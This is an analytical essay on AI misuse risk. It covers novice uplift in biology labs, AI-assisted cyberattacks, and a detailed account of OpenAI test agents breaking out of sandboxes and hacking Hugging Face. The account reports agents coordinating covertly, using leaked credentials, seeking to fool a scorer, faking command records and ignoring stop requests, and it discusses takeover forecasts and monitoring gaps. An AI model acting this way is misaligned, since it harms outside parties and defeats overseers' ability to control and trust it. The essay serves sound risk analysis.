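Novices gain a great deal from AI on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison. Yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices missed much of the help the models could have given.

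Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions, using the correct terms and including the relevant facts. A novice whose experiment has failed doesn't know which facts are relevant, and often can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Some things are also easier to show than to describe, and both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

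Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never gave a model an image. But on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check, people who used AI more did not do better, so a lack of practice with chatbots probably doesn't fully explain the results. Over the eight weeks, people who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

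Laboratory work also involves many steps in sequence, and a test of separate questions does not measure whether someone can complete them all. Suppose a job has ten steps. A person who gets each step right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of completing all ten, while at 90% per step the chance is 35%. An adviser that scores well on every question can therefore leave most users with a failed experiment, and a fairly small improvement in its advice can triple the number who succeed.

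Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to examine how much of the failure was due to the participants and how much to the AI. In one core task, participants had to choose the right materials, which they could do at a computer, before doing anything by hand. According to the original records, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 (21%) completed the task, so poor manual skill seemed to be the obstacle. The notebooks showed that many people had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) completed the task.

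The 29 who chose correctly may have been more skilled than the others, so we can't conclude that 41% of all participants would have succeeded with better advice. But the transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice, which must have ruined some participants' chances. Capability skeptics were therefore right that the AI of 2025 was too unreliable to help a novice much. That is only limited reassurance, because developers can correct a model's mistakes much faster than people can learn manual skills.

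### Have newer models changed the result?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that these models handle badly worded questions better. The researchers think a new trial could find more uplift, but nobody appears to have published one. The METR post explains why such trials lag behind the technology: the earlier trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four leading models while it was running.

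Evidence about newer models comes mostly from developers' own tests, which rarely go beyond written plans. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. OpenAI did so with GPT-5, while saying it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) keeps all three models in that family in the same high-risk category. Failing to rule out a danger is much weaker evidence than finding one, so a skeptic can reasonably object when people cite these decisions as proof that the danger is real.

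Anthropic has since made stronger claims. It says its tests indicate that Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". In a trial of the closely related Claude Mythos 5, five teams of three non-experts used the model to help write plans for a catastrophic attack. Anthropic reports that the teams rated its help as moderate to high for most parts of the work, but that every plan had critical gaps. People may overestimate how much help they are getting, as participants in the laboratory trial gradually discovered.

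Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. None rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. It proposed overly optimistic plans, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often. Anthropic concluded that the model does not cross the higher threshold, but treats it as having crossed the lower one as a precaution. MCNAIR objects in a review that the conclusion about the higher threshold may rest on the opinions of fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons.

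The clearest sign that AI could widen the pool of capable people comes from a harmless exercise. Anthropic paired biologists with doctorates, some of them specialists in plant disease, with people skilled at using AI, and gave each team 16 hours to design a defense against an invented crop disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams. With Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out slightly ahead, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. This evidence is thin, because there were only five or six teams each time and nobody tested the plans, but it fits the idea that AI can make up for much of the difference between a trained biologist and a specialist, at least on paper.

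A November 2026 study of novices found much less benefit from AI. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares plans written by novices using Reflection's new model, Beam, with plans written by novices using Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, though the study was too small for statistical significance. One person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. Reflection treats this person as an outlier, which is sensible for estimating how much the average novice benefits, but the greater concern is novices who do far better than average. If a small group includes one, a large population will include many, although this person may have known more biology to begin with.

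Companies might call their models dangerous to make them sound powerful, as critics of hype may suspect, but this would be an expensive way to advertise if it meant putting obstacles in front of paying customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the public version has strong biology safeguards and that biomedical organizations have to apply for access to the other version. Commercial interest also does not explain the laboratory trial's disappointing result for AI, since the trial was partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, the large AI developers' industry body.

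These studies suggest that unreliable AI helps people with some training more than complete novices, who get stuck on errors that someone with a biology degree might notice. If AI stays as unreliable as the modest capability assumption implies, most of the people it makes newly dangerous will already have some training. There are far fewer such people than internet users, but probably far more than specialists. No laboratory trial on this scale has tested people with some training, so the most important number in the misuse model remains one of the least certain.

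Even a large uplift would not raise the risk in proportion. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They presumably expect an attacker's other difficulties to remain, but a doubling would still be serious if the outbreak could become a pandemic.

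### Stopping an attack after the model has answered

Narayanan and Kapoor are calm about AI in large part because organizations adopt it slowly, but they do not apply this argument to misuse. In a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A skeptic who dismisses biological attacks because hospitals and banks are slow to use AI is therefore applying the argument in a way that its best-known defenders reject.

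They rely instead on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They think defenders have many opportunities to intervene in biology, because an attacker who has all the information still has to get materials, access to specialized equipment and practical know-how. They want governments to make these later steps harder by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for weaknesses in both systems. These measures work equally well against someone who learned from a chatbot and someone who learned at a university. They think restrictions on AI models would gain little time, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

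Screening is the most developed of these ideas. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. If screening stopped nine out of ten attackers who would otherwise succeed, it would cut the misuse model's 0.005 attacks a year back to 0.0005, cancelling the effect of the wider pool.

Real screening falls short of this. If nine out of ten companies screened their orders, they might stop fewer than nine out of ten attackers, because attackers can look for a company that doesn't screen. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for risky biological research, and points to gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules for such work. Customer checks are likely to be weakest against scientists like these, who usually have a legitimate reason to order DNA. AI may also weaken screening.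 In Anthropic's tests, models could get past some screening checks, though not reliably.

These gaps are a reason to improve screening, and Narayanan and Kapoor would agree, since they call the American government's record on such defenses underwhelming. But their theory of slow adoption implies that the problem is harder than they suggest. An attacker can start using a new model on the day it comes out, while organizations such as DNA companies, laboratories and health agencies need money, staff and new procedures before they can respond.

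## Can AI cause catastrophic cyberattacks without surpassing human experts?

Someone planning a biological attack still needs materials and a laboratory after an AI model has answered every question, whereas a hacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection. Failure also delays a hacker much less. A ruined experiment can waste weeks, while a program that fails to break into one company can move on to the next within seconds.

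### Why speed and numbers can matter more than originality

As in the misuse model for biology, many more attempts can outweigh a lower chance of success. A skilled team might attack ten companies a month by hand and get into two of them. An AI agent that attacks 1,000 companies in the same time and succeeds only 2% of the time would get into 20. The agent uses no technique that the team doesn't know, and it is ten times less likely to succeed at any single company.

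An agent that failed 98% of the time would be useless in most jobs, but a criminal loses almost nothing when an attack fails. The skeptic's point that agents are unreliable is therefore less reassuring for cyberattacks than for other uses of AI. It still offers some reassurance, because extra attempts do not help against a company with no weakness that the agent can find. Large numbers of mediocre attacks mainly threaten organizations that have neglected their security.

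Attackers' speed matters because organizations take time to install fixes. Publishing a fix also reveals that the software had a flaw, and attackers try to use the flaw before customers update. If 30,000 customers install a fix at a steady pace over 30 days, attackers who need one day to prepare will find 29,000 of them still exposed, compared with 5,000 for attackers who need 25 days.

### What NotPetya did without AI

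The most expensive cyberattack so far is probably NotPetya, which used no AI. On June 27, 2017, this malicious software began making data on Ukrainian computers permanently unreadable, and within hours it had spread to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. Andy Greenberg reports in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Wired, 2018) that the White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The drugmaker Merck lost about $870 million, FedEx's European subsidiary about $400 million and the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. In Ukraine, NotPetya also hit hospitals, power companies, airports and banks.

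The NotPetya attackers reused a hacking tool that had leaked from the NSA. Microsoft had released a fix for the underlying flaw more than three months before the attack, but one computer without the fix could still expose a whole company, because NotPetya could spread from it to computers that had the fix.

The attackers were probably targeting Ukraine and lost control of the malware, since it also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. An unreliable AI agent could similarly cause damage beyond its intended target.

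NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage, ten times the amount that California's law treats as catastrophic, although the law counts property loss or damage and much of the $10 billion was lost business. The attack isn't known to have killed anyone. It shows that human-level expertise is enough to cause enormous financial damage. However, the experts worked for a state, and few criminals would have wanted to destroy data they could have held for ransom.

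### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining agent software, originally written to test companies' defenses, with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC found that the weaknesses they exploited were not new. It said the agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and learned instantly from failed attempts. The agents were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that this might change. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

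The most prominent of these tools is Artex. The FBI's November notice, reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), says that Artex lets people with little technical skill attack many targets at once, and that some attackers gained high-level access to a system in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers used Artex to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies still circulate.

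On December 5 the FBI extended its warning from Artex to automated attacks in general. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) describes tools that automate every step from the first scan of a target to the theft of its data. The campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The FBI named no victims. Earlier that week, the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

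The American government uses "critical infrastructure" for banks, hospitals and government offices as well as power stations and dams, so the warning is not evidence that anyone used AI to take over the controls of a power station. Apart from the attacks that AI agents carried out during tests, the 2026 record fits the modest capability assumption well, because the tools did what competent hackers already did, only faster and more cheaply.

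### What the share of exploited flaws shows

Attackers use a small fraction of the software flaws that researchers publish. By November 13, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), more than twice the 48,150 that another tracker counted for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the firm is seeing to people searching code with AI. Yet the share of flaws that attackers have used stayed at about 1.4%.

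A constant share of a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws, which on these figures would be a rise from about 670 to about 1,400. If attackers had been unable to use more flaws than before, the share would have halved. The constant share therefore does not mean that the extra flaws were harmless.

Other counts show a smaller increase. Researchers at Cisco Talos found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google counted an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026, a rise of 71% (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). The number of published flaws is an imperfect measure. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, it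 has grown partly because more organizations are now allowed to issue the official record numbers. For that reason, the scoreboard never calculates a ratio between published and exploited flaws. Exploitation has probably increased, but it is hard to tell by how much or how far AI is responsible.

The share also does not measure damage. A flaw that lets a thief into one shop counts the same as a flaw that lets malware into every hospital in a country. NotPetya needed very few flaws. Many of the AI-assisted attacks of 2026 relied on forgotten access keys and careless settings, which a count of software flaws does not include. Attackers may also start using a flaw long after its publication, so the share for recent flaws could still rise.

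Finding a flaw is very different from harming someone with it. In October Microsoft published 1,415 flaws in its products, and attackers had used one of them, according to Talos. Citing 100,000 flaws as if they were 100,000 attacks exaggerates the danger.

### Where AI has gone beyond the modest assumption

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The simulated network was small and weakly defended, so this result alone does not show that the model surpasses human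 experts.

A skeptic could suspect that the companies' warnings about cyberattacks, like those about biology, are marketing. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unclear whether the model was much more useful in practice for finding flaws. The skeptic was therefore partly right, but only about finding flaws, which is less dangerous than exploiting them.

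Newer models have gone further. In December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defenses. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that AISI had not planted a route into the network for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). With so few runs, the true success rate could still be as low as about 78%, but even that is more reliable than the modest assumption supposes. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models also devised new techniques and built their own tools.

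The test was easier than a real attack in important ways. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The NCSC cautioned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. But it considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could get into some British company networks, especially those that are poorly protected, and it expected open models to have similar abilities during 2027.

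The clearest evidence against the modest assumption comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. The NCSC has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid. Human experts had presumably studied these algorithms for years without finding the weaknesses, so the models gave more than expert-level help.

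The two companies said the weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public and do not affect newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. According to Skinner, American security agencies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged organizations to switch to stronger encryption sooner. Skeptics can no longer argue that AI never finds anything experts have missed, though the discovery has not yet led to a known attack.

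### Do the worst attacks depend on such abilities?

The answer depends largely on how well defended the victims are. If someone broke widely used cryptography before organizations had replaced it, they might be able to read private messages or pass off malicious software as a genuine update from a trusted company. Even a well-defended organization could then become a victim. Attacking thousands of such organizations at once would probably require this kind of ability or the resources of a state.

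But attackers do not need to defeat the best-defended organizations to cause a disaster. Many hospitals and local governments run old software that they cannot easily update, and attackers can get in through flaws that experts have known about for years. In a forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC expected AI to increase the number of attacks on systems without the latest fixes. Google's figures fit this forecast. Exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026, while zero-days, which attackers use before a fix exists, rose from about eight a month to 11. If the zero-days are part of the total, exploited flaws that already had a fix rose from about 2.5 a month to seven.

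So someone can believe that the cryptography announcement is pure hype and that Mythos Preview is only a good imitation of a human hacker, and still have reason to expect a costly attack on neglected systems. More capable AI puts well-maintained systems at risk too.

### Did society already cope with "superhuman" bug-finding?

Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders can adapt to AI, as they did to earlier tools for finding flaws. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that programs have been "superhuman" at this task for years. Fuzzers feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it crash, and symbolic execution engines work out which inputs could trigger a flaw. Anyone could download these tools, including criminals, but defenders could use them too and had better access to the software they were testing. The security industry also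 paid for much of the tools' development. As a result, software became safer without any government having to restrict the tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such transitions can be disruptive. They recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major online shops and search engines, and they accept that AI might upset the offense-defense balance again. They write that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies "will be at real risk" because they are under-defended. They call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, and want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing at such places.

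One weakness of this precedent is that, for most of the history of fuzzers, a skilled person had to work out whether a crash the tool found was useful and how to build an attack on it. Few people could do this, which gave defenders time. Epoch AI's finding about Mythos Preview is worrying because it concerns exploiting flaws, the step where older tools gave attackers less help.

A second problem is that AI can find flaws faster than people fix them. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that VulnCheck had examined Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its AI, and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, about 4% were marked as fixed. The backlog is large, although some maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the list, and some of the reports may concern trivial problems.

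Big software makers are better placed. Microsoft's October total was roughly 14 times the 100 or so flaws it published each month before June. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says AI is helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But customers still have to install the fixes, and the NCSC has told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", according to The Record.

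A hospital that receives 300 fixes a month but can test and install only 100 will have 2,400 waiting after a year. If attackers use 1.4% of the flaws, about 34 of the missing fixes matter. The hospital could easily install those 34 first if it knew which they were, and CISA's list of exploited flaws helps identify them. But CISA lists a flaw only after somebody has used it in an attack, and faster attackers leave less time between the first victim and the thousandth. Rushing to install fixes also has risks, as the November outages may have shown.

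The backlog may be temporary. Talos expects the surge in new flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code, which would support Narayanan and Kapoor in the long run. In the short run, the NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, because automated defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on. Both forecasts can be right, since Microsoft and the large banks may soon be safer than before while a rural hospital with two computer technicians is more exposed for several years. The precedent of fuzzers is little reassurance for such a hospital, because it never used them itself.

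### From financial loss to mass casualties

Nearly all the harm described so far is financial or involves stolen data. Cyberattacks can kill, but mostly indirectly and in small numbers, as when a hospital loses its records and has to delay treatment. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, the health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware (malware that locks data until the victim pays) killed 42 to 67 American hospital patients on Medicare from 2016 to 2021. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, so the full toll was probably higher, but it was spread over many attacks.

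If cheap AI made such attacks ten times as common, and each remained as deadly, the estimate would rise to roughly 70 to 110 deaths a year among these patients. That would be a serious public health problem, but it might not meet California's definition of a catastrophe because the deaths would be spread over many incidents.

A cyberattack on many hospitals at once could be catastrophic, but the closest historical example was not. In May 2017, the malware WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. A 2019 study by Ghafur and colleagues found no rise in deaths. Staff went back to pen and paper, and the worst was over within days.

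A long power cut in winter would be more dangerous. In February 2021, a storm left more than four million Texas homes and businesses without electricity, many of them for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Hackers have caused shorter blackouts. In December 2015, they cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours, largely by operating equipment by hand. To cause as many deaths as the Texas storm, attackers would have to keep the power off despite such efforts, which is much harder than stealing data from an electricity company's office.

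Attackers would also need a motive to cause a catastrophe. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals. Most criminals want money, and mass deaths would bring them far more police attention and no extra income. A catastrophe is more likely to come from a government attacking an enemy's power grid during a war, or from malware that spreads well beyond its intended target, as NotPetya did. AI with modest capabilities could contribute to either by helping a less experienced state prepare the attack or by spreading the malware faster than anyone can contain it.

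With modest AI, another attack that costs billions of dollars seems quite likely, since people have already carried one out without AI. An attack that kills more than 50 people is plausible, especially if it coincides with very cold weather or a war. One that kills millions is much harder to imagine, because a large country would probably have to lose electricity and clean water for weeks. Neither NotPetya nor any attack reported in 2026 came close to that.

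## What did the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 show?

In the cyberattacks that the FBI and the NCSC described, people used AI tools deliberately. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. Hugging Face hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. Commentators soon cited the break-in as evidence of AI's power, its danger and OpenAI's carelessness, and some called it a publicity stunt.

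### How the agents got out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with one another, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages and had internet access.

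Many of the exercises were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of them. On July 8, agents stuck on such exercises found a way to leave messages for one another on the package server. They also reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the server's software. Two days later, an agent found and shared 14 working Hugging Face login credentials that someone had left in public. On July 11, agents used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its servers. Within 13 hours they had gained administrator access to several groups of its computers.

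Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13. On July 16 the company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but that it did not know which model was involved. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on July 21 OpenAI announced that they were responsible.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' behavior. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

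The three investigators' findings have limits. OpenAI set the period they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

### An attack for no purpose

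The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so the investigators could see what the agents were after. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking for information about the scoring program, so that they could fool it. OpenAI (2026) first announced that they had wanted the answers to the test, but the agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the message board. After reading a paper about ExploitGym, however, they expected the scoring program to check whether each agent had obtained its flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the flags.

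Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it." Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A few refused. One agent stopped another from emailing a researcher to ask for data because that would be manipulative, although agents on the same message board were breaking into computers. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

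This was misalignment, but not loss of control in the full sense, because Hugging Face and OpenAI could still stop the agents.

Other companies' tests also led to break-ins at outside systems. In a September assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic described four cases involving Claude models. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed that one of its models hacked another company during testing. Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into systems at three companies, according to The Indian Express.

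### Was it an impressive feat or a marketing stunt?

Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, quotes Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as calling it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously!" The programmer Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called the attack "very sophisticated".

The agents found previously unknown flaws in two companies' software and divided the work among hundreds of participants. They were also clumsy. Some crashed their own runs while experimenting, and others ignored requests to stop interfering with another agent's work. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents had "successfully completed" their objectives, but Wijk and colleagues found that they never discovered a general way to fool the scoring program. The agents had broken in to learn how to fool that program, but it was already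 easy to fool.

The break-in therefore roughly fits the modest capability assumption. The agents were much faster and more numerous than an ordinary team of hackers, but nothing they did required superintelligence. Skilled human hackers also find unknown flaws and move from one computer to the next, and the agents' judgment was poor.

Some people online dismissed the break-in as marketing. The technology journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, replied in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that OpenAI had lost control of its models and failed to notice for days that the models had hacked a partner. The order of events supports Newton. Hugging Face had already published its account and gone to the police before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. OpenAI then locked away the research model, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training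 run. A company would be unlikely to stage a stunt that delayed its own products and exposed it to lawsuits.

Klonick, a law professor who does not think OpenAI staged the attack, makes a better argument, that the company described a real failure in a flattering way. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts the industry's grandest claims, so that warnings about AI also advertise it. In its July announcement, OpenAI spoke of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and said that Hugging Face would now get special access to OpenAI's models to improve its defenses, which in Klonick's view made the victim a customer.

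Klonick's criticism fits the July announcement well, but it fits the August one less well because OpenAI also listed many of its own mistakes there. In any case, a company can exaggerate its product's power while describing a real attack, and Hugging Face's own records show that someone or something broke in.

### The case for negligence

Klonick thinks the important story is how poorly OpenAI contained its models. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agrees. In an interview quoted by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf said that OpenAI had neglected "very basic engineering practices", and that talk of autonomous models lets the company avoid responsibility while making its products look unstoppable. In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests, the writer Eryk Salvaggio accuses OpenAI of turning off the safety mechanisms, setting impossible tasks and leaving open a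 route to the internet.

OpenAI's own account supports much of this. One of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and that agents were reaching the internet. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the package server. A security alert the next day led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On July 4, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the flaws it had found and resumed the hacking tests on July 7. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

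OpenAI also had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Critics overstate some of their claims. Salvaggio writes that OpenAI turned off all the safety mechanisms, but the sandboxes and network restrictions were on. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous requests, which makes sense in a test of hacking ability. According to Wijk and colleagues, neither model was a "helpful-only" version, trained to comply even with harmful requests.

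OpenAI had restricted the agents' access, but they found a flaw in the restrictions. That description is more accurate than Klonick's, written before the August reports, that someone left the door open. The flaw would be a decent excuse if this had happened only once. But by July 7, OpenAI knew that agents had recently taken over the same package server, and it let new agents use a rebuilt copy.

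Khlaaf says that basic engineering could have "perfectly prevented" the incident. This is plausible for strict isolation, with no shared server connected to the internet, but less clear for the other safeguards. OpenAI later found that giving the models the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tests. If this had cut the number of attackers from 700 to seven, those seven might still have been enough, since a single agent found the credentials and a single agent first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. But with so few agents misbehaving, the message board might never have become popular enough to matter.

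### Was it a warning about superintelligence?

Andrea Miotti represents ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI. According to Klonick, Miotti argued that the break-in demonstrated the threat from superintelligent AI, and repeated the group's call for an international ban on developing it.

The break-in is poor evidence that superintelligence is coming, because none of the agents was superintelligent, but it is better evidence about whether a very powerful AI would be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed can give it goals its developers did not intend. Something like this happened at OpenAI when an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program during training found a way to copy it instead, and the training process rewarded the result. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had increased during training that contributed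 to the research model.

The agents also collected passwords and administrator rights, sometimes without a clear plan for using them. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts this, since access is useful for almost any goal. But the agents' goal was to pass a test, and their written reasoning showed no wish to harm anyone. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together and keep trying, so the behavior may partly reflect training choices that OpenAI can change.

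Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, expressed more alarm individually than in their joint report. Cotra's personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Cotra as saying it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra expected that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and thought it plausible that a takeover could follow.

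Some evidence supports this worry. Between July 13 and 19, after the attack on Hugging Face, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Many agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained faked commands or results. But all the fakes the investigators found were small trials, and the agents were almost always trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

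Cotra's conclusion depends on another large jump in agents' abilities, cooperation and willingness to deceive. The six months run until about the end of February 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the forecast is right. Even if it comes true, the 50% figure is hard to interpret because nobody knows which of the remaining steps toward a takeover would be the hardest. The investigators also did not examine whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

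### Negligence and dangerous agents

Gary Marcus saw evidence of both stronger systems and weak oversight. Newton similarly argued that AI companies are responsible for their models' actions and do not fully control them. This combined reading fits the facts best, because the break-in needed both the company's lapses and the agents' abilities. Failing to contain a system is negligent only if the system can do harm. If OpenAI had made the same mistakes with the chatbots of 2023, probably nothing would have happened. If it had isolated and monitored its 2026 agents properly, it would probably have caught them before they reached Hugging Face.

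In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) compares the attack to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disrupted much of the early internet after a graduate student released it in 1988. The worm was also an experiment that got out of hand, and it did harm without having any intentions of its own.

Much of the argument over the word "rogue" is therefore irrelevant. Salvaggio prefers to call a group of agents a "stochastic flock", after "stochastic parrot", a critical name for language models, which produce likely sequences of words. The whole attack can be described in these terms. Training made certain words more likely, some of those words were commands, and the commands opened Hugging Face's servers. As Newton points out, a company under attack is unlikely to care whether the attacker is sentient.

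Salvaggio's description even gives a reason to worry more. He stresses that "1,200 agents" means one model (strictly, two) run 1,200 times, so the same mistake can happen 1,200 times. Hospitals face the same danger if they all rely on one model. In the break-in, the agents' messages to one another increased this danger, because one agent's decision to attack gave the others a reason to do the same.

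The readings differ mainly over what will happen as models improve. Critics such as Khlaaf suggest that good engineering would solve the problem, while Cotra fears that agents will soon be able to get around even good engineering. The July break-in cannot settle this, because OpenAI's engineering was not good enough for a fair test. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google suggest that containment mistakes are common, which is a problem on either view.

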